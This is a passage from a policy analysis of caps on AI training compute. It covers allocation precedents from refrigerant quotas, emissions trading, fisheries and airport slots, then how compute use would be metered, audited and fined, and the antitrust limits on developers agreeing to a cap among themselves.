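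EPA then had allowances to spare, because the companies' best years added up to less than the treaty limit. It had raised the possibility of auctioning them, but nobody commented on the idea. Most commenters wanted the spare allowances to go to the existing holders, and EPA divided them among those holders in proportion to their baselines. Incumbents received more than they had used in their best baseline year. One importer had asked EPA to set a fair share for late entrants before giving out the whole total, since small companies lacked the resources of the large producers.

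Nine commenters feared that a producer might stop making an HCFC, keep its allowances, and profit from selling a more expensive substitute. Three wanted EPA to cancel unused allowances, and six wanted EPA to give them to other holders. EPA did neither because it thought giving out the full total of allowances would ensure enough supply.

Companies without allowances could still enter the refrigerant business by recovering, cleaning and selling used HCFCs, which required no allowances. In later years EPA deliberately issued fewer allowances than the market needed so that this trade would grow. According to EPA's 2013 rule, recycled material was to cover 20 per cent of demand for HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, in 2010 and 29 per cent in 2014.

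The shares from the 1990s were still in use in 2014, apart from permanent transfers. When EPA asked whether it should base the shares for 2015 to 2019 on more recent years, two companies suggested 2005 to 2007 and two opposed any change. EPA was open to the idea but said it had no evidence that newer baselines would help the environment. An agency with a duty to protect the ozone layer has little reason to care which company sells the refrigerant, so newcomers cannot count on it to update the shares.

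This evidence shows how the rules treated newcomers, but not how many companies they kept out. Some companies would have stayed out anyway, because the law was going to end the market for new HCFCs.

### How two companies enlarged their baselines

EPA let companies convert allowances for one HCFC into allowances for another, adjusted for the damage each does to ozone. In early 2008 two producers, Arkema and Solvay, asked to convert HCFC-142b allowances into HCFC-22 allowances. EPA's form had one box for current-year allowances and another for baseline allowances. Both companies ticked the baseline box, and EPA did not object.

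The conversion was valuable because EPA was about to cut the two chemicals by very different amounts. Its schedule for 2014 allowed 0.47 per cent of the baseline for HCFC-142b and 26.1 per cent for HCFC-22. Take a company with a baseline of a million kilograms of HCFC-142b. Without a conversion, it could sell 4,700 kilograms in 2014. The ozone weights are 0.065 for HCFC-142b and 0.055 for HCFC-22, so converting the baseline gives:

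1,000,000 × 0.065 / 0.055 ≈ 1,180,000 kilograms of HCFC-22

At 26.1 per cent, that allows about 308,000 kilograms in 2014, some 65 times as much. (The calculation ignores a deduction of 0.1 per cent on each transfer, and the effect of the conversion on the percentage itself.)

Recognising the conversions would reduce competitors' allowances. EPA first estimated how much new HCFC-22 the market needed, then divided that amount by the sum of all baselines to get the percentage of its baseline that each company could use. A larger sum therefore meant a lower percentage for everyone. EPA calculated that recognising the conversions would give two companies 38 per cent and 912 per cent more HCFC-22 allowances, and every other company 16 per cent fewer. A 16 per cent loss means the conversions had raised the sum of the baselines by about 19 per cent, since 1/1.19 ≈ 0.84.

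In December 2009 EPA refused to count the conversions in the baselines for 2010 to 2014, partly because it feared that companies would manipulate the system before every future cut. Arkema and Solvay sued and won. In *Arkema Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Brown (2010) wrote for two of the three appeal judges that EPA could forbid such conversions in future but could not undo ones it had approved. EPA had sent Arkema a letter listing the converted amounts as its "current baseline".

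Judge Randolph dissented, arguing that EPA had never promised to carry conversions between chemicals into a new period, and that Solvay's own request had defined "permanent" as covering 2008 and 2009. He added that Arkema could have escaped the 99.6 per cent cut and still made HCFC-142b by converting its HCFC-22 allowances back each year.

Two competitors, Honeywell and DuPont, then challenged the conversions themselves. In *Honeywell International, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, Kavanaugh (2013) called the allowances a "zero-sum system" because the extra allowances for Arkema and Solvay had reduced Honeywell's. The court accepted that this injury gave Honeywell the right to sue, but it rejected the claim because the *Arkema* decision bound it. By then EPA also disagreed with that decision.

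The first ruling also disrupted the market. It took effect in February 2011 and, as EPA interpreted it, cancelled every company's baseline for both chemicals. Without a baseline, nobody could legally make or import them. In August 2011, EPA issued a temporary rule for that year. In January 2012 and January 2013, it had to write to companies promising not to enforce the ban for a limited time if they stayed within stated amounts. EPA issued the final rule in April 2013, five years after the companies had filed their forms. The rule gave them extra allowances to make up for those they should have had in 2010.

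Honeywell and DuPont had argued that if Arkema had a right to its baseline, they had a right to their shares. EPA replied that allowances are privileges and that no company is entitled to a particular number or share. It added that both companies kept as many kilograms of baseline as before. This was true, but each kilogram now brought a smaller annual allowance.

The dispute is strong evidence of how much effort companies will put into their baselines when the total is fixed. It is much weaker evidence about concentration, because the allowances moved between established companies, which may have made the HCFC-22 market either more or less concentrated.

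### HFCs and the choice of baseline years

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced HCFCs. They do not harm the ozone layer, but they can warm the climate hundreds to thousands of times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. The American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of 2020 requires US production and consumption of HFCs to fall to 60 per cent of a baseline in 2024, 30 per cent in 2029 and 15 per cent in 2036.

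The Act left it to EPA to divide the allowances. Pan (2025), in *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, describes the formula. EPA takes each company's three highest years between 2011 and 2019, averages them, and divides the result by the sum of all companies' averages:

share = own average of three highest years / sum of all such averages

To qualify, a company also had to be active in 2020, unless the pandemic had interrupted its business.

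Suppose one company sold 40 units every year, while a younger competitor sold nothing through 2015 and then 10, 20, 30 and 60 units from 2016 to 2019. The younger company sells 100 units in 2020. Its share of the quota depends heavily on which years count.

| Method | Older company's average | Younger company's average | Younger company's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years, 2011–2019 | 40 | 13.3 | 25% |
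| Three highest years, 2011–2019 | 40 | 36.7 | 48% |
| Three highest years, 2011–2020 | 40 | 63.3 | 61% |

EPA's method is therefore much more favourable to a growing company than a plain average would be, but it still leaves out the most recent growth. IGas, which sells refrigerants for existing equipment, objected that its part of the market had grown in recent years and that the old data favoured companies that did not serve that part.

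EPA gave several reasons for using data only through 2019. The pandemic had disrupted trade in 2020, the newer data had been through fewer checks, and changing the shares would unsettle companies that had already adapted to the first allocation. The agency also suspected that companies had stockpiled HFCs in 2020 because they expected the Act. Such stockpiling would be a case of companies inflating a baseline, but IGas disputed the claim and the court did not need to decide the question.

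In August 2025 the court ruled for EPA. It found that 2020 was unusual enough to leave out, as IGas had conceded in its comments, and that avoiding disruption was a sufficient reason by itself. EPA did not have to study how much the shares would change. A trade association whose members accounted for 70 per cent of the heating, cooling and refrigeration market by value had also supported leaving out the newer years. Established companies had good reason to support this, though the members presumably included many that merely use HFCs.

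In the same case, the refrigerant company Choice made the broader claim that Congress had unlawfully left EPA to decide who receives allowances. According to Climate Litigation Database's *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. EPA*, Choice said the rule had given others, including end users such as the government, more than 20 per cent of its market share. The Act required EPA to meet the full needs of certain essential uses first, which leaves less of a fixed total for everyone else. An exemption for safety research would also leave less for other users if the regulator took it out of a fixed compute cap.

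Pan answered that Congress had given EPA enough guidance by modelling the Act on the CFC and HCFC programmes, in which EPA had followed past market shares. The court thus accepted grandfathering partly because earlier programmes had used it. The appeal court refused to rehear the case in September 2025, according to Inside EPA's *Court Declines To Rehear Firm's Nondelegation Challenge To HFC Law* (2025). Choice then told the Supreme Court that EPA was choosing who could participate "in a multibillion-dollar market", as quoted in the Climate Litigation Database, but the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

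The EPA set aside a small pool of HFC allowances, less than 3 per cent of the consumption allowances for 2022, partly for new importers. A pool that small may help a few small importers but can hardly change which companies dominate the market. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of the one-third cut in the overall cap in 2024, which left every company with less to sell.

### Europe's larger reserve

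The European Union reserved more for newcomers, and many more applied. Its Regulation 517/2014 limited the HFCs that companies could put on the market from 2015, counted in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Each established company had a reference value, which was the average amount it had put on the market in the past. It received 89 per cent of that value multiplied by the percentage of the baseline allowed that year. In 2018, when the limit was 63 per cent, a company with a reference value of 1,000 tonnes received 1,000 × 0.63 × 0.89 ≈ 561 tonnes. The remaining 11 per cent or so went to companies without a reference value and to established ones that asked for more.

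The EU combined a reserve with a rolling baseline, recalculating reference values every three years from recent sales. A newcomer that used its quota could therefore earn a larger and more secure share later, which the American HCFC rules did not allow.

The number of companies applying for quotas as newcomers grew from a few hundred to well over a thousand in about five years. Some of this growth was probably ordinary entry, since a refrigerant importer needs little more than a supplier, a customer and a warehouse. But refrigerant prices in Europe rose severalfold in 2017 and 2018, which made a free quota much more valuable. Officials and established importers suspected that many of the new companies were shells, set up by the same people to collect several quotas.

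If anyone can claim an equal share of the reserve, people have an incentive to own several companies, and real newcomers lose most. When 300 companies share the reserve, each gets about 0.037 per cent of the total quota. When 1,500 share it, each gets about 0.007 per cent. An honest newcomer's share has then fallen by four fifths, and someone who owns ten of the companies gets ten times as much as the newcomer.

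In 2019 the European Commission began to treat companies with the same beneficial owner as a single applicant. Regulation 2024/573 later required newcomers to have several years of experience in trading chemicals or servicing equipment. It also introduced a quota charge of 3 euros per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. A tonne of HFC-134a, a common refrigerant, counts as 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so its quota costs 4,290 euros.

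The charge discourages companies from collecting quotas they don't use, but a quota worth more than 3 euros per tonne still yields a rent. Newcomers also have to pay the charge before they have sold anything, and the experience requirement keeps out some honest newcomers along with the shell companies. The number of registered companies is a poor measure of competition, because a thousand companies with tiny quotas might put little pressure on the largest suppliers, and shell companies put none on them.

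### What trade did to the first allocation

Most of these disputes would matter less if companies could easily trade quotas and reach the same result however the quotas were first allocated. The best test of that idea is Southern California's Regional Clean Air Incentives Market (RECLAIM), which began in 1994. It gave several hundred factories, refineries and power plants free credits to emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. Each facility's allocation of credits was based on its past activity and shrank over time. New facilities received none for free and had to buy them.

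Fowlie and Perloff (2013), in *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs*, found no detectable effect of a plant's credit allocation on its emissions. Simply comparing plants would be misleading, because a large refinery received more credits than a small factory and would have emitted more under any system. The researchers instead relied on somewhat different allocations among otherwise similar plants, which arose because the regulator had randomly assigned plants to two groups whose credit years started six months apart.

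This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of companies before and after a rule, because part of the allocation was random. It supports Montgomery's theoretical result. But failing to detect an effect does not prove there was none, and the test covered existing plants, so it cannot show whether the need to buy credits stopped anyone from building a new one.

Trading quotas can also concentrate an industry. By the late 1980s, the surf clam fishery off the Atlantic coast of the United States had so many boats that regulators let each one fish for only a few hours every two weeks. In 1990 the government divided the annual catch into tradable quotas and gave them to boat owners, mainly according to their past catches. It reserved none for newcomers and did not limit how much quota one owner could hold.

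The number of boats catching surf clams fell from 128 in 1990 to 59 in 1992. Quotas very probably caused most of that fall, because it followed within two years and quotas removed the need for extra boats. Under the old rules, an owner who wanted more fishing hours needed more boats. Once the quota belonged to the owner, one boat could catch what three had caught before.

The number of competitors fell less than the number of boats, however. An owner who retired two of three boats kept the same share of the catch, while other owners sold or rented out their quota and stopped fishing. The number of boats dropped so quickly because the previous rules had kept far too many at work, and an industry without surplus equipment would not change as much. The fishery had also been closed to additional boats for years before 1990, so newcomers already had to buy their way in, and tradable quotas changed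 what they had to buy.

### Airport slots

A slot is permission to use a crowded airport at a particular time. Under the European Union's Regulation 95/93, an airline that uses a series of slots at least 80 per cent of the time in one season keeps it for the same season the following year. Slots that airlines lose or return go into a pool with any new ones, and half of the pool goes first to new entrants.

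New entrants have first claim on half of the airport slots in the pool, but the pool contains only the slots that established airlines did not keep. Suppose an airport has 1,000 slots a day and 20 return to the pool. New entrants have first claim on 10 of them, or 1 per cent of the total. An airline also stops counting as a new entrant once it would hold five slots at the airport on that day. This limits a new entrant to two return flights a day, which is rarely enough to challenge an airline with hundreds.

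London's Heathrow follows rules of this kind, and British Airways and its sister airlines still hold about half of the slots there. Airlines may trade slots at Heathrow, and Oman Air reportedly paid 75 million dollars for a single pair in 2016. Entry can be this expensive when incumbents receive the right to operate for free. The slot rules are not the only source of British Airways' strength, however. A large airline can offer connections that a small one cannot, so it might dominate its home airport under other rules too.

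The requirement to use slots prevents airlines from holding them unused, but it gives airlines a reason to fly when they have few passengers. In December 2021, when the pandemic had reduced travel, Lufthansa said it would operate 18,000 unnecessary flights that winter to keep its slots, even though the EU had temporarily lowered the requirement to 50 per cent. Lufthansa was asking for looser rules at the time, so it had a reason to make the number sound large. Ryanair, a competitor, replied that Lufthansa could sell the seats cheaply instead.

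### What could carry over to compute

| System | Rule for shares | Effect on entry | Effect on concentration | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US HCFCs | Best year of 1994–1997 | Late entrants only up to April 1999; others had to buy allowances or sell recycled material | Shares stayed fixed, apart from permanent transfers | Strong on disputes, weak on entry |
| US HFCs | Three best years of 2011–2019 | Small reserve; recent growth not counted | Unclear | Strong on the rule and the court's reasons, weak on effects |
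| EU HFCs | 89% by past sales, the rest mainly for newcomers | Many registrations, some of them suspected shells | Many more quota holders, but perhaps few serious competitors | Moderate on registrations, weak on competition |
| RECLAIM | Past activity | New plants had to buy credits; effect not measured | No detectable effect of allocation on who emitted | Strong for existing plants |
| Surf clams | Mainly past catch | Newcomers had to buy quota | Boats fell by more than half | Strong on boats, weaker on owners |
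| EU airport slots | Use in the previous season | Half of a small pool | Incumbents keep most slots | Moderate, since large airlines have other advantages |

The baseline disputes would very likely recur under a compute cap, because they came from allocating a fixed total by formula and had little to do with refrigerants. IGas went to court over one year of data in an industry whose products and customers change slowly. AI developers grow much faster, so the disputes could well be worse, because a single year of data would matter far more to them.

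Shell companies are also a risk wherever registration is cheap and allowances are free and valuable. A compute regulator could ask applicants to show that they have chips and staff, which would be a better test than experience in trading chemicals. The beneficial-owner rule would be harder to apply, because the companies that supply Anthropic and OpenAI with computing also own large stakes in them. A rolling baseline would encourage pointless training runs, much like Lufthansa's flights. Developers could disguise these runs more easily than an airline can disguise empty flights, because a useless experiment looks much like a useful one.

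RECLAIM's result, which supporters of free allowances would most like to borrow, transfers poorly to AI training. Several hundred plants took part, many in unrelated industries, so an oil refinery had no reason to withhold credits from a glass factory. Frontier developers are few and compete directly. The surf clam result also depends on the industry, since the size of the fall in boats reflects how many surplus boats there were. Quotas would still probably push AI training towards fewer and larger holders if large runs are more valuable per unit of compute. Compute has no equivalent of recycled refrigerant, because nobody can recover an operation that a chip has already performed.

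Newcomers could also start small in all six systems. An importer can begin with one container of refrigerant, and an airline with one flight a day, and each has something to sell. But a developer that wants to compete at the frontier needs enough allowances for a whole training run, and a reserve the size of the EU's might not cover even one.

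## How use would be measured and excess punished

Suppose developer D starts the year with 10 allowances, each worth $100 million and covering 10^25 FLOP of training. It rents 30,000 H100 chips from a cloud company and uses them for both training and serving customers. By the end of the year, the regulator has to know how much of the work on those chips was training and whether D trained anything on chips it did not report.

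*How to Catch a GPU* sorts the methods in eight proposals into three tasks and judges whether each task is feasible.

| Task | Methods proposed | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure monitored chips follow the rules | Inspectors, cameras, meters, repeating declared work | Technically sufficient, because inspectors can shut a site down if other checks fail; some cheaper methods are unfinished |
| Bring new chips under monitoring | Tracking production, a registry of chip locations, factory inspections | Technically sufficient while so few factories can make the chips |
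| Find hidden chips | Satellites, electricity records, whistleblowers | Mostly works for sites above about 10,000 H100s that nobody is hiding; the first task to fail as smaller sites become powerful enough to matter |

"Technically sufficient" is a narrow judgement, because the paper leaves out legal and commercial obstacles. Shutting down a data centre would also be an extreme response to a developer that exceeded its quota by one allowance. The paper assesses whether inspectors could stop a developer from crossing a threshold, whereas a quota needs a yearly figure for compute use that is accurate enough to base charges on.

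### Registering the chips

In January, D's cloud company reports the type, serial number and location of all 30,000 chips. Chip makers report what they shipped, so the regulator can compare the two lists. The companies already keep most of this information for their own accounts. This registry is a proposal that appears in seven of the eight plans in *How to Catch a GPU*.

An inspector can check a serial number, but a chip may move after the inspection. *The Closing Window* recommends that governments require new chips to prove their location in order to work. That would not help with the millions of chips already in use.

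Some chips may never enter the registry. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, and *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that further tracing would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. A regulator that can demand sales records should do better within its own country. But at 40 per cent utilisation, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could do about 12.5 units of training a year (using the MIRI draft's figure for the chip's speed), a quarter more than all of D's allowances permit.

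The evidence that satellites can find sites of that size comes from a single analysis. It detected every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, and missed all four smaller ones. *How to Catch a GPU* cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if their owners are actively hiding them. Unlike illegal CFC production, hidden training also leaves nothing in the air for scientists to measure.

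### Declaring the run and metering it

In February, D declares that it will use 20,000 of its chips for about four months on a run of 8 units, and keep 2 units for experiments. In one scheme for checking such declarations, developers would notify a government or international body before training a highly capable model, and cloud companies would then check the notice before giving them access to a large cluster. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* considers this scheme promising and technically feasible. The EU's AI Act already requires companies to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but it does not add up the compute a company uses for training over a year.

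Once the run starts, the cloud company can meter it in two ways, which *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) calls theoretical and empirical. The theoretical method multiplies the number of chips by their rated speed, the hours D had them and an assumed utilisation. It requires only billing records, which are hard for customers to falsify. At 40 per cent utilisation, D's 30,000 chips perform about 37.5 units in a year.

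The empirical method uses measurements instead of an assumed utilisation. Counters inside the chips record how many instructions the chips execute, and the cloud company can also measure traffic between chips and the power they draw. Heim and colleagues found that some companies already collect such data to maintain and improve their service. Power is a rougher guide than the counters because it does not rise in proportion to the work done.

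A regulator that did not trust the cloud company would need its own meters. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes power meters and network monitors that inspectors could add to existing hardware. These would reveal tampering and measure activity without showing what the chips were calculating. More advanced monitoring built into the chips would take a few years to reach enough of the world's computing. Experts disagree about whether it could work between rival states. Their estimates range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

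Developers could try to avoid a reporting threshold by splitting a run among several cloud companies, so that each sees only a small part. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend recording how fast a customer is computing as well as the total. A yearly quota is less vulnerable to splitting, because the regulator adds up all of D's computing across companies. Splitting helps D only if some of the work goes unreported, for example because the rules exempt small users.

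Foreign data centres are a more serious gap. A domestic regulator could require D to declare chips it rents abroad and could check D's accounts for the payments, but it could not inspect the site or read the meters without the host government's help.

Reporting by cloud companies is also less useful when the developer owns the chips, because companies like Google and Meta would be reporting on themselves. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to computing inside a company, which closes the legal loophole, but the reports still wouldn't come from an independent party. Even a separate cloud company may have a reason to undercount if it owns part of its customer, as Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic.

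### Telling training from serving customers

D's chips performed 37.5 units of work, and D says that 10 of those units were for training. The regulator can confirm the total by counting chips and hours, but to confirm the training figure it must know what the other 27.5 units were for.

The largest training runs are fairly easy to recognise because thousands of chips work at a steady rate for weeks, exchange data in regular patterns and communicate little with the internet. In one test that Heim and colleagues cite, software was 95 per cent accurate at telling AI workloads apart across ten model designs. They warn that this would be harder in real data centres, because researchers in such studies mostly ran the workloads themselves, on a small range of hardware.

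An error rate of 5 per cent may also be too high. Suppose a cloud company runs 1,000 large jobs that customers describe as inference, and 20 of them are really training. Software that is right 95 per cent of the time would catch 19 of the 20 but also flag 49 of the 980 real inference jobs, so only 28 per cent of the flagged jobs would be training. The flags would help decide where to send an inspector, but would not be grounds for a fine.

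Reinforcement learning is even harder to measure because much of it is technically inference. If D labelled the model's practice attempts as customer service, the meters might show nothing unusual. An auditor would have to check who requested the work and whether D later trained on the results.

Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the declared work and check whether they get the same result. Three of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include this. Repeating a job can show that D described it correctly, but not that D declared every job.

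Some chips, including the H100, have a sealed area that can prove certain facts about a program without revealing the rest. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested this feature for checking training declarations. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that it would keep secrets safe from every government.

### Telling safety research from capabilities research

If the cap exempts safety research, an auditor who can read all of D's code may still not know how many allowances D owes, because the same research can make a model both safer and more useful. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is one example. AI Futures Project expects most research to be mixed in this way, and D's staff would know far more than the regulator about how the research is likely to be used.

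The group's answer is compulsory publication, which it designed for its rule that companies spend at least 25 per cent of their compute on safety. Auditors would mainly check that a company had published the code and results of its safety work, instead of judging the work's purpose. If D used 2 units of exempt compute to find a better training method, it would pay for all of that compute and its competitors would get the method for free. Competitors could also see whether D was labelling obvious capabilities work as safety research. A company could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety organisations.

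Requiring publication could make the safety research less useful, because companies may keep their best models and code out of experiments to avoid revealing them. The results would then be less informative about the systems they sell. The proposal therefore lets researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold more details. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any progress in capabilities was published. They would still have to recognise capabilities research, so the proposal reduces the number of difficult judgements but does not eliminate them.

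Publication creates another problem under a total cap. If D published a more efficient training method, every developer could get more out of its compute, including developers in countries without a cap. AI Futures Project also describes an alternative to publication, in which auditors check that the work is safety research and estimate how much it would improve the company's frontier models. That would keep efficient methods from spreading, but it relies on auditors making the kind of judgement that publication was supposed to avoid.

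### Who would do the audit

Outside evaluators have begun to work inside AI companies, but for now their job is to assess risk. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, office space and access to its internal systems. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

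OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations in November. The work described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* covers model behaviour and safeguards, not how much compute OpenAI uses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

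A compute auditor would need job logs, cloud bills and meter readings. Access to the model's architecture would also help, since the auditor could then estimate training compute from the number of parameters and the amount of data. If the estimate were 12 units and D had declared 8, the auditor would have reason to investigate. An auditor whose access was limited as METR's was at Anthropic might be unable to make this check.

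Companies also currently choose their own evaluators, which would be a poor arrangement for audits that can lead to fines. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. Amodei proposed in November that legislation should require audits and embedded evaluators. According to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, the audits could block the deployment of unsafe systems. These powers would concern safety, so a quota would still need its own rules for auditing compute.

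Employees are another source of evidence. The AI Futures Project thinks interviewing and protecting whistleblowers could be enough to check how companies divide their compute, if the government is willing to impose harsh penalties. This is more plausible for a large undeclared run, which many people would have to know about, than for a few mislabelled jobs.

### Privacy and trade secrets

To confirm that D's other 27.5 units served customers, an auditor might want to read what the customers asked. Those records can contain medical questions, business plans or private conversations. Cloud companies generally do not inspect customers' code or data without permission unless the law requires it or they need to do so to keep the system running. AI Futures Project acknowledges that devices that monitor network traffic could expose users too. It suggests using AI systems as auditors because their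 memory can be wiped after they report their conclusions.

Training records also contain information that competitors would want. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the things the company considers commercially sensitive. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Under the terms announced in October, Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. METR can publicly object to redactions without revealing what they cover.

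A quota would make some of these secrets harder to keep, since public accounts would reveal the size of planned runs, as bargaining over allowances does. The regulator could publish individual accounts a year late and release only the total until then. But with five developers, each could subtract its own use from the total and make a good guess about the others' use. An auditor that worked for several developers, as METR does for Anthropic and OpenAI, would also have to keep each company's information from the others.

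### Surrendering the allowances

After the year ends, D gives the regulator one allowance for each unit of training, and the regulator cancels them. This step needs nothing new, since EPA has kept similar accounts for ozone-depleting chemicals. The regulator could instead require D to hold the allowances before it starts the run, as EPA did for CFC production. D would then be less likely to exceed its allowances without noticing, but it cannot know exactly in advance how much compute its experiments will need.

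The audit will not be exact either. Larsen and Dean hoped to reduce the error in a compute audit to about 6 per cent, so a reading of 10.6 units could come from a developer that used exactly 10. If the regulator ignored differences that small, every developer could use 6 per cent more than it had paid for, and a cap of 80 units would effectively be 84.8. If the regulator charged for the top of the range instead, D would have to surrender 10.6 allowances for 10 units of training, and the extra cost of $60 million would give it a reason to install better meters.

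### How large the fine has to be

Suppose D trains with 11 units and has only 10 allowances. By not buying another, it saves the allowance price, P. If the chance of detection is q and the fine is F, the expected cost of cheating is q × F, so compliance is cheaper when:

F > P / q

With an allowance price of $100 million and a 25 per cent chance of detection, the fine has to exceed $400 million. If D must also buy the missing allowance when it is caught, cheating costs q × (F + P), and the fine has to exceed:

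P × (1 − q) / q

That comes to $300 million.

| Chance of detection | Smallest sufficient fine | If D must also buy the missing allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $111 million | $11 million |
| 50% | $200 million | $100 million |
| 25% | $400 million | $300 million |
| 10% | $1 billion | $900 million |

Better detection can therefore replace much of the fine. The regulator should also set the fine as a multiple of the allowance price. If the price tripled to $300 million and the fine stayed at $400 million, the expected cost of cheating at 25 per cent detection would be only $100 million.

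False accusations raise the fine needed to deter cheating. If the audit wrongly accuses honest developers 5 per cent of the time, cheating raises D's risk of a fine by only 20 percentage points, from 5 to 25 per cent. Without the duty to buy the missing allowance, the fine then has to exceed $100 million/0.20 = $500 million.

D may also gain more from cheating than the price of an allowance. If its competitors refuse to sell, cheating lets D do training that it could not otherwise do. Suppose the extra unit lets D release a model before its rivals and is worth $1 billion. At 25 per cent detection, the fine then has to exceed $4 billion. If D can pay no more than $2 billion, no fine it can pay would deter it, and the regulator would have to raise the chance of detection above 50 per cent.

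A fine alone would leave D with the model it trained over the limit. Deducting the excess from D's next allowance would at least keep the two-year total within the cap. Under grandfathering, the regulator could also withhold D's 8 free allowances for the following year, worth $800 million. Cloud companies could suspend D's account. Heim and colleagues say these companies already use suspension widely, but it would also cut off D's customers.

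### What delay does to enforcement

*The Closing Window* examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to do so. It lists 15 developments that would make enforcement harder, and classifies five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible.

The spread of chips is one of the difficult problems. Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, but smuggling and ordinary sales are putting chips in more places. Governments may make this worse by stockpiling chips before an agreement begins, or by refusing to let inspectors into military data centres. Better methods for training across distant sites would make scattered chips more useful.

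Progress in algorithms is almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a method. The paper cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a job that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years, and satellites may not detect a site that small.

A dangerous model is just as hard to eliminate once it exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a small cluster can run it. The files of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, so they are easy to copy. No method exists for proving that a developer has deleted every copy. A government that acted after a dangerous model existed would have to monitor inference on small clusters as well as training on large ones.

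The four reversible problems are developers defeating the monitoring, AI companies' political influence, states refusing inspections, and governments failing to punish violations. *The Closing Window* argues that states must expect violations to have consequences but does not say how large a penalty should be.

These classifications are judgements, and the paper comes from MIRI, which wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI development. One hidden run could defeat a ban meant to prevent a catastrophe, but a quota meant to slow large companies could still work despite some hidden use. By the paper's own account, its measures are less useful to governments that would accept considerably less certainty. Its argument about delay still applies to a quota, because any quota depends on knowing where most of the chips are.

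Because nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, the paper recommends starting early with measures that do not limit AI development. Governments would track chips, require companies to report their stocks, and fund monitoring tools that can withstand attacks by states, since most existing tools are prototypes or demonstrations. They would also encourage small buyers to rent computing instead of buying chips. This would make chips easier to track but leave newcomers more dependent on cloud companies that own stakes in the newcomers' competitors.

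## Who could impose a cap: companies, one government or a group of states

AI developers could agree on a cap among themselves, a government could impose one on its own companies, or several governments could adopt one by treaty. Companies could move fastest, but rivals that divide a total amount of compute among themselves may break competition law. One government could make a cap legally binding, but only on companies within its jurisdiction. A treaty could cover all the leading developers, if governments could agree on how much compute each country may use.

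### Agreements among companies

A company can slow its own AI development without anyone's permission. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It also bars each new frontier model from working on future models for 14 days, except on safety. OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Brockman, write in *People must remain in control of the future* that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. These measures did not bind other companies, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, although it must have done much of the training earlier.

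Companies that agree to slow down together have to consider Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. It forbids agreements "in restraint of trade", which courts take to mean unreasonable restraints. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, courts treat some agreements between competitors, including price fixing and restrictions of output, as illegal per se, without examining their effects. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

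If developers A, B, C and D agreed to train with 80 units of compute in total and split them 32, 24, 16 and 8, they would be fixing a total and each member's share, as cement makers in a cartel would. Customers would wait longer for better models, and Holland & Knight describes an output restriction as covering the quality and pace of production as well as the quantity. That would weaken a defence the developers could raise, that training compute is an input and that training less would free more chips to serve customers.

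The law firm Holland & Knight expects a court to treat companies much more favorably if they jointly fund safety research, while each sets its own timetable, than if they agree to slow down. A shared cap on total compute cannot take the legally safer form, because its purpose is to limit what each company does.

A safety motive would give AI companies limited protection under antitrust law if they agreed on a cap. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe structures, and the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a justification for suppressing competition. In a closer case, the US government accused the large carmakers in 1969 of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, but they settled before a verdict. AI companies would be delaying a technology they consider dangerous rather than one that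 protects the public, but as in the carmakers' alleged agreement, rivals would be agreeing to do less research than competition would have made them do.

Private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses, and a court can make any one member of the agreement pay the whole sum. If customers proved that a cap had cost them $2 billion, company A alone could owe $6 billion.

Amodei wrote in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman said days later that companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. The two statements are compatible because Altman was talking about independent auditors and "safety cases" (written arguments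 that a training run will be safe), which a company can adopt without agreeing on anything with its rivals.

### What existing exemptions cover

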